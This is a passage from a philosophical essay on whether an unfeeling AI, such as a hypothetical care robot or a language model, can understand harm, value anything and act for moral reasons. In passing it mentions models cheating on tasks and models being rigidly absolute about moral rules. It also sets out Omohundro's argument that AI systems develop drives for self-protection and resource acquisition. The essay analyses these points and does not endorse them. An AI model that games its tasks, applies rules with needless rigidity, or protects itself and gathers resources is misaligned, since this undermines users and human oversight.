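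None of this shows whether the models feel anything. If one model cheated on its tasks more often than another, differences in training could explain the gap, so it would be odd to conclude that only the one that cheated less had a conscience. A person with strong feelings may cheat constantly, and the nurse's zombie twin would score the same as the nurse on all of these tests.

Véliz predicts that only a sentient being could deal adequately with ethical problems. The evidence bears on this prediction only if we already assume that the systems feel nothing.

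### Are present systems agents at all?

Some philosophers think current AI systems are not agents, so it is a mistake even to ask how well they respond to reasons. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, define agency as goal-directed action that responds to the environment. A bacterium qualifies because it constantly adjusts its course toward food and away from poison to survive. They argue that AI systems only optimize objectives that others set, and depend on fixed data instead of learning from what happens to them.

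The bacterium is an awkward example for this argument because it did not choose its goal either, and it is even less able than a language model to question that goal. Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival is the bacterium's own goal because the bacterium itself benefits. But then moral agency would depend on having something at stake rather than on being free of preset objectives. It is unclear why it should, since people can act for the sake of strangers when they have nothing to gain.

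The point about fixed data is stronger, but it applies more to chatbots than to agents, which can run a command, read the error message and try something else. An agent may retain none of this the next day unless it has saved notes. This is a limitation, but people with severe amnesia can still act.

Formosa and colleagues also argue that current systems lack full autonomy, which requires having one's own values and being able to reflect on them critically. They compare the systems to people who grow up under severe oppression, because others impose values on both. But this comparison does not show that the systems lack moral agency. A man brought up to believe that he must always obey his father is less autonomous than most people, but he still does wrong if he poisons a neighbor on his father's orders.

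The more serious charge is that the systems cannot revise their values. A language model can often defend its values as fluently as it can criticize them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a worry from Haas and colleagues that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of their own. If so, it is hard to claim that a model has revised its values just because it criticizes them. One sign of real revision would be a lasting change in how the model behaves across many tasks, for reasons it could defend.

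In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies more generally that reasons guide a language model's outputs. A language model calculates how likely each next word is and usually picks one partly at random, and Keshet rightly says that randomness is not choice. But Pattison and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness, and the models still discussed what was wrong with unjust rules. Keshet also argues that probabilities learned from data fully describe how a model works. But a complete description of the nurse's neurons would not mention reasons either, and that would not show that she had none.

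In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a machine can respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible, because it lacks autonomy. He imagines a Moral Decision Machine, which applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations and takes account of the differences between them. He thinks it responds to moral reasons just as people do, but is not autonomous because it always defers to the people whose decisions it stores. A man who gave up eating meat solely because a wise friend told him it was wrong would have a similar problem, even if the friend was right.

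This is a good objection to the machine Gudmunsen describes, but it is less clear that it applies to language models. They also learn from what people have written, but those people disagree, so a model cannot simply defer to all of them. Children learn morality from others too, and we stop saying that they merely defer once they can explain why something is wrong and sometimes tell their parents they disagree. A model can produce such explanations and objections, but *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* questions whether they have much to do with what the model decides.

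Gudmunsen thinks design often takes away autonomy as well, because a designer is another agent and often causes what the designed agent does. He does not think this is true of every possible design, and he suggests that artificial agents could become autonomous by evolving, since evolution is not an agent. A language model falls somewhere between a designed agent and an evolved one, because its developers choose its data and rewards but not its individual answers.

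Gudmunsen argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. Formosa and colleagues leave open that a future system without consciousness might be a limited moral agent if it could weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new cases. They add that range matters, since a toaster that deliberated about whether to warn people of a hot surface would still have only one moral decision to make.

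### Can morality be learned but not written down?

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no such system could exist, because no machine can exercise moral judgment. They reasoned that a machine could do so only if people could codify morality in a complete set of rules, which they and Véliz hold to be impossible. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but the argument applies to any machine that makes moral decisions.

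The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying a moral code mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, however carefully the code was written. For example, a rule against breaking promises needs an exception for emergencies, and then somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser leave open what moral judgment needs besides rules. It might be experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together.

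The weak point is the assumption that a machine needs a moral code. Zhu and Lazar recall that people used to expect that giving machines moral understanding would mean programming in a moral theory or finding another way for them to learn values. Instead, developers trained models on enormous amounts of text and then on people's ratings of their answers. They wrote rules for learning without listing every exception to the rule about promises. The Moral Decision Machine doesn't need such a list either, because it compares new cases with old ones.

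Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that a trained model is still a program. Its behavior follows from a kind of code, made up of billions of stored numbers and the instructions for combining them. But the code McDowell had in mind was a set of moral principles that anyone could apply correctly without moral judgment. He denied that such a set exists, and nobody could read one off the numbers in a language model. If "codifiable" means only that some calculation could produce the right answers, his argument gives no reason to think morality isn't codifiable, and a nurse's brain might be carrying out such a calculation too.

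However, learning from examples does not guarantee good judgment. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models tend to be more rigid and absolute about moral rules than people, although prompting them to reason as people do can help. The models that refused to help users get around unjust rules often behaved as if they had a complete moral code to follow, though they did not.

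## Understanding harm without having felt it

Véliz would deny that a system could be a moral agent if it had never felt anything, even if it noticed every moral reason, weighed it well and acted on it. She holds that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without "experiential knowledge of pain", which the care robot lacks.

This premise could mean that a being that has never felt pain can't know what pain is like, can't have the concept of pain, or can't understand why it is wrong to cause pain. Only the last claim bears directly on moral agency. A nurse may not know what a kidney stone feels like, but this hardly shows that she can't act for moral reasons. And a toddler may have some concept of pain, and know that biting hurts his brother, without understanding why he shouldn't bite.

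### Mary's first burn

A 1982 thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson helps separate knowing what something is like from having the concept of it. Mary is a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the physical facts about color vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. The philosopher David Lewis replied that Mary gains only abilities, such as imagining and recognizing red. Others say she gains only a new way of thinking about facts she already knew.

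Semler points out that people in this debate assume Mary had the concept of red before she left her room. She could say which fruits turn red as they ripen and which traffic light means stop, but she didn't know what red looks like.

Semler thinks the same is true of pain. People apply one concept to their own pain and another, third-personal concept to someone else's. A being that had only the third-personal concept could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is bad. But it would have to use the concept flexibly. If the care robot could think that the patient is in pain and that the visitor is tired, but not that the visitor is in pain, it would not have the concept. This test is demanding but does not require the robot to feel anything.

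Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, retells Mary's story with pain instead of color. This Mary knows all the physiology of pain but has never felt any until she burns her hand. Mørch thinks she then learns both what pain is like and why people avoid it. Before, Mary could explain their behavior only by physical laws, and she could always ask why those laws held. Now she can say that people avoid pain because it feels like *this*, and there seems to be nothing left to ask. Mørch adds the case of Maya, who has never felt pain and does not know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict at once that others will also try to avoid this feeling, unless they have a reason to put up with it.

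The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009) that a first pain also brings new normative knowledge, or knowledge of what we have reason to do. As Mørch summarizes the argument, the sufferer learns why pain is bad and why we should not inflict it on others. This is the premise Véliz needs. If Kahane is right, Mary could know in her room that hurting people is wrong, but she could not know why it is wrong.

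However, a person can know why an act is wrong in more than one way. Suppose that before her accident Mary refuses to test a painful device on a man who has not agreed to it. She explains that he would beg her to stop, be unable to think about anything else, and suffer only to satisfy her curiosity. Someone who had felt pain might give the same reasons. If a colleague then asks why a state that people beg to end is bad, Mary can only repeat that they find it unbearable, whereas after the accident she can remember the pain in her own hand. Before the accident she lacks the last step of the explanation. This is a real gap, but people often have one like it in their moral explanations. A man may understand that he should keep a promise because a friend is relying on him, and have no answer when someone asks why that matters.

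### The color detector

Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that a being without feelings could not fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness, a view Semler discusses at length. For Rodogno, to call an act wrong is, roughly, to say that it deserves a response such as guilt or anger, so using the concept correctly requires understanding when such emotions are appropriate.

Rodogno compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind person who has a device that identifies the frequency of light from everything she touches. She can tell that a tomato matches a fire engine, and she can make most of the inferences about color that sighted people make. But he thinks she cannot grasp why some colors are associated with calmness and others with tiredness, because these associations depend on how the colors look. He thinks an agent without moral emotions would likewise miss some aspects of morality.

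Semler makes three replies. The blind person has the concept of red even if she cannot make every inference that involves it. She could also learn the missing inferences, for example by studying how blue affects the brain, or by reasoning that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Finally, nobody has shown that an agent without emotions would misapply the word "wrong".

The reply about having the concept of red is less decisive than it looks, because the calming effect of blue is a small part of what people know about color, whereas Rodogno thinks emotions are central to wrongness. Humor may be a better comparison, and Rodogno would be right if wrongness were like funniness. A man with no sense of humor could learn which jokes make people laugh, and perhaps predict this better than a comedian, but it would be odd to say he knew what was funny about them.

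But wrongness depends much more than humor does on features you can point out to someone who does not share the feeling. If a nurse says it would be wrong to read a patient's letters, she can explain that he wanted to keep them private and trusted the staff with his belongings. A listener who felt no indignation could check whether this was true and ask whether it also applied to a postcard pinned above the bed. An explanation of a joke would give the humorless man much less that he could check or apply to other cases.

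### Six abilities

Someone could use the word "wrong" correctly by following a rulebook, without understanding why anything is wrong. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills listed six abilities she thinks a person needs to understand why something is so. She suspects they are also enough, as long as the explanation is true. The table applies them to the care robot, which has to understand that giving the tenfold dose would be wrong for the reasons it gave the nurse.

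| Ability | What the care robot would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Work out how each fact the nurse mentions counts against the dose |
| Explain it in one's own words | Answer the nurse, then put the point differently for a worried relative |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Conclude that the dose would be wrong after learning only about the risk, the lack of consent and the lack of benefit |
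| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Conclude that it would be wrong to sedate a noisy patient just to give the staff a quiet night |
| Give the reason, starting from the conclusion | Name the danger to the patient, and not the price of morphine, after learning only that the dose would be wrong |
| Give the reason for a similar conclusion | Explain that the noisy patient would bear a risk for other people's convenience |

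Semler says none of these abilities requires consciousness, and it is hard to find one that does. The robot has already explained itself to the nurse, but the tasks about the noisy patient are better tests because a robot that had only stored an explanation about morphine would fail them.

The overdose case also shows that understanding a harm can't always depend on having suffered it. The main danger is death, possibly a painless one, which the nurse has not experienced. Véliz could reply that the nurse knows what it is like to be alive, and therefore understands what the patient would lose. That is reasonable, but it means that experiencing something good can substitute for experiencing the harm.

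Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that the abilities Hills requires for moral understanding exclude people who understand morality but cannot explain it. Sliwa's example is Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing because she responds to what matters in each situation. When someone asks for her reasons, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Yet she can guide a friend who dreads meeting a quarrelsome relative. Her questions help the friend notice what she had overlooked, and the friend leaves knowing what to do. Sliwa concludes that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, whether through reasoning, perception, imagination or emotion.

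On this account, the robot's fluent answers are evidence of understanding but do not amount to it. The account also supports the view that the robot could understand harm, because a being that lacks one way of gaining moral knowledge may have others. Sliwa says that someone with impaired emotional responses can compensate by becoming better at moral reasoning, but she does not consider someone who has never had any emotional responses.

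Sliwa thinks first-hand experience can teach people things that reasoning does not. Her example is George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. On his way to the gallows, the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell suddenly realized what it means to kill a healthy, conscious man. But Orwell learned this by watching, not by suffering anything similar. A robot with a camera could notice the same step and infer that a man who still cares about keeping his feet dry has a life that is far from over, though it might not be struck by this as Orwell was.

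Other wrongs are harder for an unfeeling observer to understand. Sliwa finds it plausible that nobody can fully appreciate the shame of a sexual assault survivor, or the isolation of a domestic violence victim, without having been through something similar. In these cases, the victim's feelings are part of what makes the act wrong. If nobody can fully appreciate pain without having felt it, an unfeeling being doesn't fully understand the feature that makes causing pain wrong. This is a better argument for Véliz's premise than the one about concepts, because it works even if such a being can think about pain.

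### What victims know

In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) develops this argument using the case of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. An eminent scientist sexually harassed her. She developed chronic back and neck pain, and she quit when she did not get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she was too ashamed to describe the harassment and said her reasons were personal. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Vanello argues that part of the wrong in such cases is the pain of having to rebuild one's sense of self as someone to whom this has happened, and that only victims fully understand what that is like.

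Vanello is responding to the philosopher Lidal Dror, who imagines Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement. Jane knows all the descriptive and moral facts about the oppression of Black people in the United States but has never experienced it. Dror grants that she doesn't know how it feels, but thinks she can understand how racism works. In Dror's view, the important thing is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like. Vanello is right that the hurt is itself part of the wrong, but Jane can know that without knowing what the hurt feels like.

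Vanello also accepts that once victims have worked out a concept such as sexual harassment, other people can learn it and use it to recognize new cases. He thinks people who have not suffered a wrong have a responsibility to learn about it so that they do not help perpetuate it. So a man who harasses a colleague cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody has ever harassed him. What victims know deepens moral understanding, but people can be morally responsible without it. However, the harasser has presumably been hurt or humiliated in some other way, and that may be all the experience he needs.

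### Is a little experience enough?

Véliz requires only that people have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, because they can extrapolate from there to kinds of pain they have never felt. For example, someone who has never given birth can empathize with a woman in labor and want to relieve her pain.

Semler doubts that extrapolating from one's own experience explains much about how people understand harm. Mel has been sad, but she can't claim to understand depression on that basis, and a depressed person could justly criticize her if she did. Someone who has never been a refugee can still understand that being one matters morally. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

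The case of Mel shows only that having been sad is not enough to understand depression. It may still help, and someone who had never been sad might understand depression less well than Mel does. Someone who has never been a refugee has probably been afraid, homesick or tired, and can combine these experiences. The octopus is Semler's best example, because human experience gives so little idea of what its suffering is like. But people who call it suffering assume that it feels bad to the octopus, and they know from their own lives what feeling bad is like. Semler concedes that all her examples involve people who feel something, so none shows that a being with no experience could understand harm.

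A kind of suffering that humans never feel would be a harder test for Véliz. Suppose visitors from another planet tell us that our radio transmitters cause them a feeling that is nothing like pain, fear or sadness. They beg us to stop, and would rather lose a limb than endure another hour of it. We would understand why we ought to switch the transmitters off, and the visitors could fairly blame us if we didn't bother. Véliz could say that we know from our own experience what it means for a feeling to be bad. But we would learn everything else about this feeling from what the visitors say and do, and the care robot could learn it the same way.

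Still, that one thing may be important. The care robot also avoids things, such as puddles, but it does not suffer when it fails. If it has never felt anything, it may find it hard to see why a patient's attempts to avoid a needle matter more than its own attempts to avoid a puddle. People can tell it that the needle hurts the patient, but it has never known the difference between a state that hurts and one that only causes avoidance.

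This only partly answers Semler's question of why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, because the robot can learn that there is a difference and which beings it applies to. People face a similar problem when they wonder whether a crab is in pain or just withdrawing its claw. Semler also asks how having had bad experiences helps anyone understand morality more broadly. It is not obvious how having felt pain would help someone see what is wrong with rigging an election.

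### Knowing how much pain matters

An unfeeling being would have to learn about pain from others or work it out for itself. Many philosophers are uneasy about people who take moral claims on trust. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) considers one explanation, that people ought to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgments. Sliwa discusses Hills's example of Eleanor, who accepts a friend's word that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. She can repeat the reason, but she cannot say whether it applies to fish or to animals that farmers treat better. A robot that had only stored the sentence "pain is bad" would be in much the same position.

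Sliwa thinks Eleanor only needs to know more. Her friend knows many ways farming can be cruel, such as crowding animals or separating them from their young, and knows which of them actually occur. Over many conversations, Eleanor could learn enough to understand. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* also argues that people can gain moral understanding from what others tell them, if they cooperate with the speaker instead of merely deferring. The care robot could do something similar by asking a patient whether his pain keeps him awake and whether he would accept drowsiness in return for relief.

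Some knowledge is hard to put into words, however. Sliwa notes that an art historian may know exactly which shade of blue a painter used and be unable to describe it precisely. A patient may also know things about his pain that he cannot describe. A nurse who has had the same illness might recognize them from a gesture, but she might also assume too quickly that he feels what she felt.

People can also learn from others how strong a reason is. In another of Sliwa's examples, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and does not know whether to say so. He sees that honesty and his friend's feelings both matter, but not which matters more. Someone whose judgment he trusts tells him that he has stronger reasons to be honest, and Samir comes to understand why he should speak. The robot could likewise learn how pain compares with other things patients care about, such as staying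 alert or going home early. But Samir already saw why each consideration mattered, and a defender of Véliz's premise would deny that the robot sees why pain matters.

The robot that can only repeat "pain is bad" does not understand why pain matters. A robot with Hills's six abilities could say what pain does to people, why they want it to stop, and when they would accept it for the sake of something else. It would know a great deal about why pain matters, but not how pain feels. Not knowing how pain feels would probably make it worse at comforting a patient or recognizing humiliation, and a hospital might reasonably give those jobs to someone else.

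Such shortcomings look more like a lack of skill than a lack of moral agency. A man who has never been lonely may be a poor companion to a widow, but he still does wrong if he mocks her, and he can have a moral reason to visit her. Shallow understanding would rule out moral agency only if it left a being unable to work out what would wrong people and why. Nobody has shown that having no feelings must have this effect, but without a real example, nobody has shown the opposite either.

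Véliz could accept that the robot knows how much the pain matters to the patient but reply that the pain does not matter to the robot. That objection depends on her other premise, that a being without feelings cannot value anything, rather than on what the robot understands.

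## Caring, wanting and moral motivation

Véliz holds that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and that a being that values nothing has no moral reasons to act on. On this view, a machine's so-called values would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. She draws on David Hume's account of motivation and later philosophers' work on caring to connect valuing with feeling.

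### Passions, felt and unfelt

On the Humean view, beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Two nurses may both believe that a patient is in pain and that the morphine is in the cabinet, yet only one fetches it. The other lacks a passion, Hume's word for states such as desire, hope and fear, but she need not be mistaken about anything. Véliz concludes that a machine with no feelings would have no moral motivation.

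Hume thought of desires as felt. In *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he classes desire among the impressions that arise "immediately from good or evil, from pain or pleasure". *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* argues that Hume's calm passions are felt too, even those so calm that people mistake them for reason. On its account, a passion is violent because it disrupts a person's usual ways of thinking.

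The claim about motivation does not depend on any of this. Beliefs alone cannot motivate action because they only represent how things are. If the patient stops breathing, the care robot should give up its belief that he is breathing but keep its goal that he breathe, and try to revive him. An agent needs goals as well as beliefs, but this argument does not require a goal to feel like anything. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire "by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling". Semler calls this the contemporary Humean account. Someone who holds it can agree with Hume that the robot could not act without desires, and also hold that the robot has desires.

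### What caring is

Véliz also quotes Harry Frankfurt, who says that a free agent guides his conduct by "what he really cares about". The quotation supports her argument only if caring requires feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Frankfurt attributes the capacity to care to people's ability to form desires about their own desires. A nurse who would like to go home early may also want not to act on that desire, because she has promised to sit with a dying patient. Such a commitment can last for years, whatever she feels on a particular evening. If desires need not be felt, the nurse's zombie twin can have the same commitment.

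Shoemaker (2003), in *Caring, Identification, and Agency*, does use "caring" to mean felt emotion. In a passage that Véliz quotes, he says that a being unable to feel would "by definition" be unable to care, and that all its options would be "on an equal footing". The definition may be good, but the claim about options doesn't follow from it. The care robot ranks the patient's life far above the staff's convenience, and it stops its other tasks when his breathing slows. Its options are equal only in that none feels better than another, and Shoemaker's definition doesn't explain why a moral agent needs them to feel different.

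Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring combines lasting concern with emotion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, someone who cares about a person has a motive to promote that person's welfare for its own sake and pays attention to how the person is doing. The carer also feels good when things go well for the person, afraid when the person is in danger and relieved when the danger passes. The nurse's zombie twin has the motive and the attention, along with states that function as fear and relief do. The twin may care or fall just short of caring, but she has much more than a list with numbers.

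### Could an unfeeling being want someone to live?

Semler says that a being without consciousness could want other people to be well off. Whether it could depends on what wanting is. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) distinguishes three main theories, which explain desire by action, by pleasure or by a kind of learning. Other philosophers combine several features. The table applies these theories to the care robot's supposed desire that a patient live.

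| Theory of desire | What it would be to want the patient to live | Could an unfeeling robot want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | To be ready to do whatever it believes would help him live | Yes |
| Pleasure-based | To be apt to feel pleasure at the thought that he lives, or displeasure at the thought that he dies | No |
| Learning-based | To treat his living as a reward, and learn from it | Yes, if it learns this way |
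| Combined | To have enough of the usual marks of desire, such as action, attention and pleasure | Perhaps, if it can do without pleasure |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the action-based theory of desire is the most widely held, but the theory may attribute desires that people don't have. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may find himself serving that way, even though he badly wants to avoid a double fault. The learning-based theory has the stranger consequence that a creature could want sunny days even if it could neither move nor feel. On that theory, a computer version of Menace, the noughts-and-crosses machine, might want to win.

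So the robot would have to want the patient to live for the patient's own sake, and not merely as a means to something else, such as a low death count for the ward. One could tell these desires apart by offering to move the dying man to another ward, where his death would go on that ward's record. A robot that wanted only a low count would agree, while one that wanted him to live would object if the move reduced his chances of survival. It is hard to see why it would need a feeling to object.

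### The man who turns on radios

Smithies defends the pleasure-based theory in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, which gives Véliz the support she needs. He argues that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it, or displeasure when imagining its absence. Zombies feel neither, so on this view they want nothing.

One of Smithies's arguments uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man has a tendency to turn on every radio he sees, though he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thinks the tendency gives him no reason to turn on radios. Smithies infers that the man does not really want to turn them on, since wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it. Smithies thinks the missing element is pleasure in the thought of a radio that is on. If the care robot is like this man, saving patients is equally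 pointless from its point of view.

A little pleasure would make the man easier to understand, since we could regard the radios as his hobby. But suppose he believes people trapped under a collapsed building will hear the radios and know that help is near. He now has an excellent reason, even if the thought gives him no pleasure. Quinn himself held that the man needed to think something good would come of what he did. Smithies objects that children and animals can act sensibly without any such thought. That is a fair objection to a general theory of desire, but it has little force here, because moral agents in the strict sense can think about what is good. The care robot is more like the man who believes he is helping trapped people, since it can say what good it does by withholding the morphine.

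Smithies also denies that actions require desires. He discusses a follower of Kant who takes no pleasure in the thought of doing his duty. Smithies says this man has no desire to do it but can do it anyway because he believes it is right. Véliz has to defend the claims that actions require desires and that desires require feeling, because an unfeeling being must lack motivation only if both are true. Smithies accepts the claim about desires, while many contemporary Humeans reject it but hold that actions require desires.

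### Motives on one occasion and over a lifetime

Semler also responds to hedonistic psychological egoism, the theory that people always act for their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject this theory. They accept that a nurse may sit with a dying man for his sake, and not for the warm feeling it gives her. Semler concludes that moral motivation could exist without feelings. She also replies that Kantians think people should follow the moral law regardless of what they desire or feel.

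The reply about egoism shows only that the nurse's feelings need not be her goal. It leaves open whether she could want the man not to die alone if she were unable to feel. As Smithies points out, even if desire consists in a disposition to feel pleasure, it need not be a desire *for* pleasure. The thought that the man will have company may please the nurse, but her goal is still that he not die alone.

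Semler cannot safely rely on Kant either. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers quotes a remark from Kant's lectures that rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure would know objects "without being moved by them". A Kantian today can disagree with the remark, but it shows that someone can stress reason over feeling and still doubt that an unfeeling being could be an agent.

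Véliz could also answer that unfelt motives, like unfelt beliefs, may be possible only for a being that sometimes feels. A nurse at the end of a double shift may turn a patient to prevent bedsores and feel nothing. She would still be upset to find that he had sores because of her. Smithies describes a depressed woman who wants to go on watching a game although it gives her no pleasure. Her depression blocks but does not remove her disposition to enjoy it. The nurse's motive may similarly depend on feelings she is not having at the moment, whereas the robot has no feelings for a motive to depend on.

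Experiments on rats leave the same gap. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that raising rats' dopamine levels made them run faster toward sugary food, but they licked their lips no more often when they ate it. Rats with depleted dopamine might starve unless someone fed them, yet they showed the usual signs of pleasure when fed. Chalmers takes such findings to suggest that motivation does not require pleasure, and he sees no reason why a being without even the capacity for pleasure could not be motivated. Smithies thinks the rats with extra dopamine are like the man with the radios, because they are driven toward food without wanting it. Whether or not the rats with extra dopamine wanted the food, all the rats could presumably feel. The experiments therefore show that motivation and pleasure can occur separately, but not that a creature that had never felt anything could have motives.

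This is a good answer to Semler's examples, but it does not establish Véliz's premise. Véliz would still have to explain what the nurse's capacity for feeling contributes on the night when the nurse feels nothing. Perhaps it has kept the nurse attentive to patients over the years. If so, something else might keep the robot attentive, and Semler accepts that something would have to.

### The objection from drives

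Some AI researchers think sophisticated machines will have a substitute for felt motivation. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would develop "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The objection is that machines with drives have motivation, and that moral motivation requires little more.

Véliz replies that the word "drive" is misleading. Human drives such as hunger influence people through felt urges. Calling a program driven just means that it does what its designers built it to do, and perhaps finds more efficient ways of doing it.

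Véliz is right that Omohundro's drives bring a machine no closer to morality. A machine that protects itself to finish a task would protect itself just as hard if the task were fraud, but so would a machine that felt its drives. The objector needs a different example, a machine that tries to keep people from harm because it judges harm to be bad. Véliz would reply with the claim in dispute, that even this machine could not change course in response to a reason unless it felt moved by that reason.

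Semler observes that people sometimes have to decide against an urge they feel. A nurse may strongly want to keep a rude patient waiting but still treat him when his turn comes. A follower of Hume could say that a calm passion for fairness, which she did not notice, outweighed her irritation. That may be true, but if we assume an unnoticed feeling whenever someone acts well without a noticeable one, no example could count against the theory.

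### A Vulcan on the ward

We can test the sentience requirement alone by imagining a being that is conscious but feels neither pleasure nor pain. Chalmers calls such a being a Vulcan, after the characters in *Star Trek*, although those characters have emotions and have learned to control them. His Vulcan sees, hears and thinks consciously. It feels no joy when it succeeds or distress when it fails, but it may still try to advance science or help the people around it because it judges these goals to be important.

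*Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd, 2024) discusses whether Vulcans matter morally for their own sake. Chalmers thinks they do, and that it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. David DeGrazia considers similar beings, angels who do things simply because they are right. He doubts that they have anything at stake, and he is not sure that "values" is the right word for aims they don't care about emotionally. Shepherd finds both judgments somewhat compelling.

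This is a debate about moral patients, and nothing about moral agents follows from it directly. It would be monstrous to kill an infant too, and an infant is not a moral agent. Conversely, even if nothing is at stake for DeGrazia's angels, they may be able to do right and wrong. The case for a Vulcan's moral agency needs an argument of its own, which might run:

1. A Vulcan nurse can judge that a patient's life is important for his sake.
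2. This judgment can lead her to stop an overdose, either by itself or by giving her a desire that she does not feel.
3. Someone who stops an overdose because of such a judgment acts for a moral reason.
4. Therefore, a Vulcan can act for moral reasons.

One response is to deny that Vulcans are possible. Shepherd notes that complex thought may always bring some sense of effort or curiosity, which is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant. He thinks this may well be true of humans but is hard to defend for every possible mind. Véliz would also find it awkward to defend, since she grants that such beings are conceivable.

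She would do better to attack the first premise and say that a being for whom nothing has ever felt good or bad can use the word "important" but cannot find anything important. Chalmers answers that Vulcans live by their judgments about what is important. He says we may reserve the word "caring" for something emotional, but living by such judgments still seems to be a sort of valuing.

Chalmers reports a subtler objection from Smithies. The nurse's belief that a life is important can justify what she does only if the belief is itself justified. That justification must originate elsewhere, and Smithies thinks it originates in feeling. Chalmers replies that one could say the same of mathematical beliefs, which nobody traces back to feelings. Perhaps some beliefs need no further support, or perhaps they support one another. The parallel strengthens the case for the Vulcan, though it is easier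 to accept without further support that two and two make four than that a stranger's life matters.

Chalmers also imagines people whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. He asks how much they matter, but we can also ask what they can do. A woman with a hundredth of the usual feeling who keeps her promises and looks after her patients seems to be a moral agent. It would be odd if she stopped being one when she lost that last hundredth but went on keeping her promises. Véliz suggests that moral agency may require some minimum sensitivity to pleasure and pain. Some minimums do make sense, since a camper needs at least one match to light a fire. But we know what the match does, and it is much less clear what the last trace of feeling does for the woman.

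I find no decisive objection here, so the argument gives Véliz serious trouble.

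## Evidence from people whose feelings are impaired

Vulcans and zombies are hypothetical, so philosophers look for real people who resemble them in some way. These people seem to lack a feeling that matters to morality but reason about as well as anyone else. If they are ordinary moral agents, the missing feeling is not necessary for moral agency, but if they cannot grasp right and wrong, perhaps reason is not enough. Philosophers have argued this way about psychopaths and autistic people. People born unable to feel pain provide the closest human test of Véliz's claim that one must have felt pain to understand harm.

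### Moral wrongs and broken rules

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of guilt. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* calls it "the archetypal empathy disorder". Researchers score people on a checklist, either in total or by groups of traits called facets.

In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave psychopaths a task that others had designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) describes how the examiner asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychopaths did not reliably make this distinction, which Blair explained by their lack of empathy. Someone unmoved by a victim's suffering has no more reason to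 avoid hitting people than to avoid parking on a double yellow line, since both are merely against the rules.

The psychopaths' mistakes do not fit this explanation well. If they regarded every rule as a convention, they should have said that hitting would be fine if somebody in charge allowed it. Instead, they tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed because they were prisoners hoping for early release. That is possible, but then the task measured what they wanted the examiner to believe. His sample was also small.

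Later studies did not find the same deficit. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, compared 45 young male offenders with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium and 39 with low. When the normal rules applied, the groups were equally good at telling moral from conventional wrongs. The high scorers tended to find both kinds more permissible than the low scorers did, the opposite of what Blair's adults said. Levy adds that they had trouble using an authority's permission to tell the two kinds apart.

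Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the offenders that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asked them to pick out which, so that nobody could look reformed by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders performed, but IQ and some facets of psychopathy did.

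Levy objects that this was a different test. Blair asked prisoners what they thought was wrong, whereas the new version in effect asked them what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist could answer that question about a community whose morality she rejects. Knowing how many acts belonged in each group also helped the prisoners. Levy points out that intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in their answers, and that those with the strongest emotional deficits did do worse.

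Levy's objections are good reasons to doubt that the study shows psychopaths have moral knowledge. But Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that there is not enough data to say psychopaths *cannot* know what is morally wrong, and the objections don't undermine that conclusion.

### What I think and what people think

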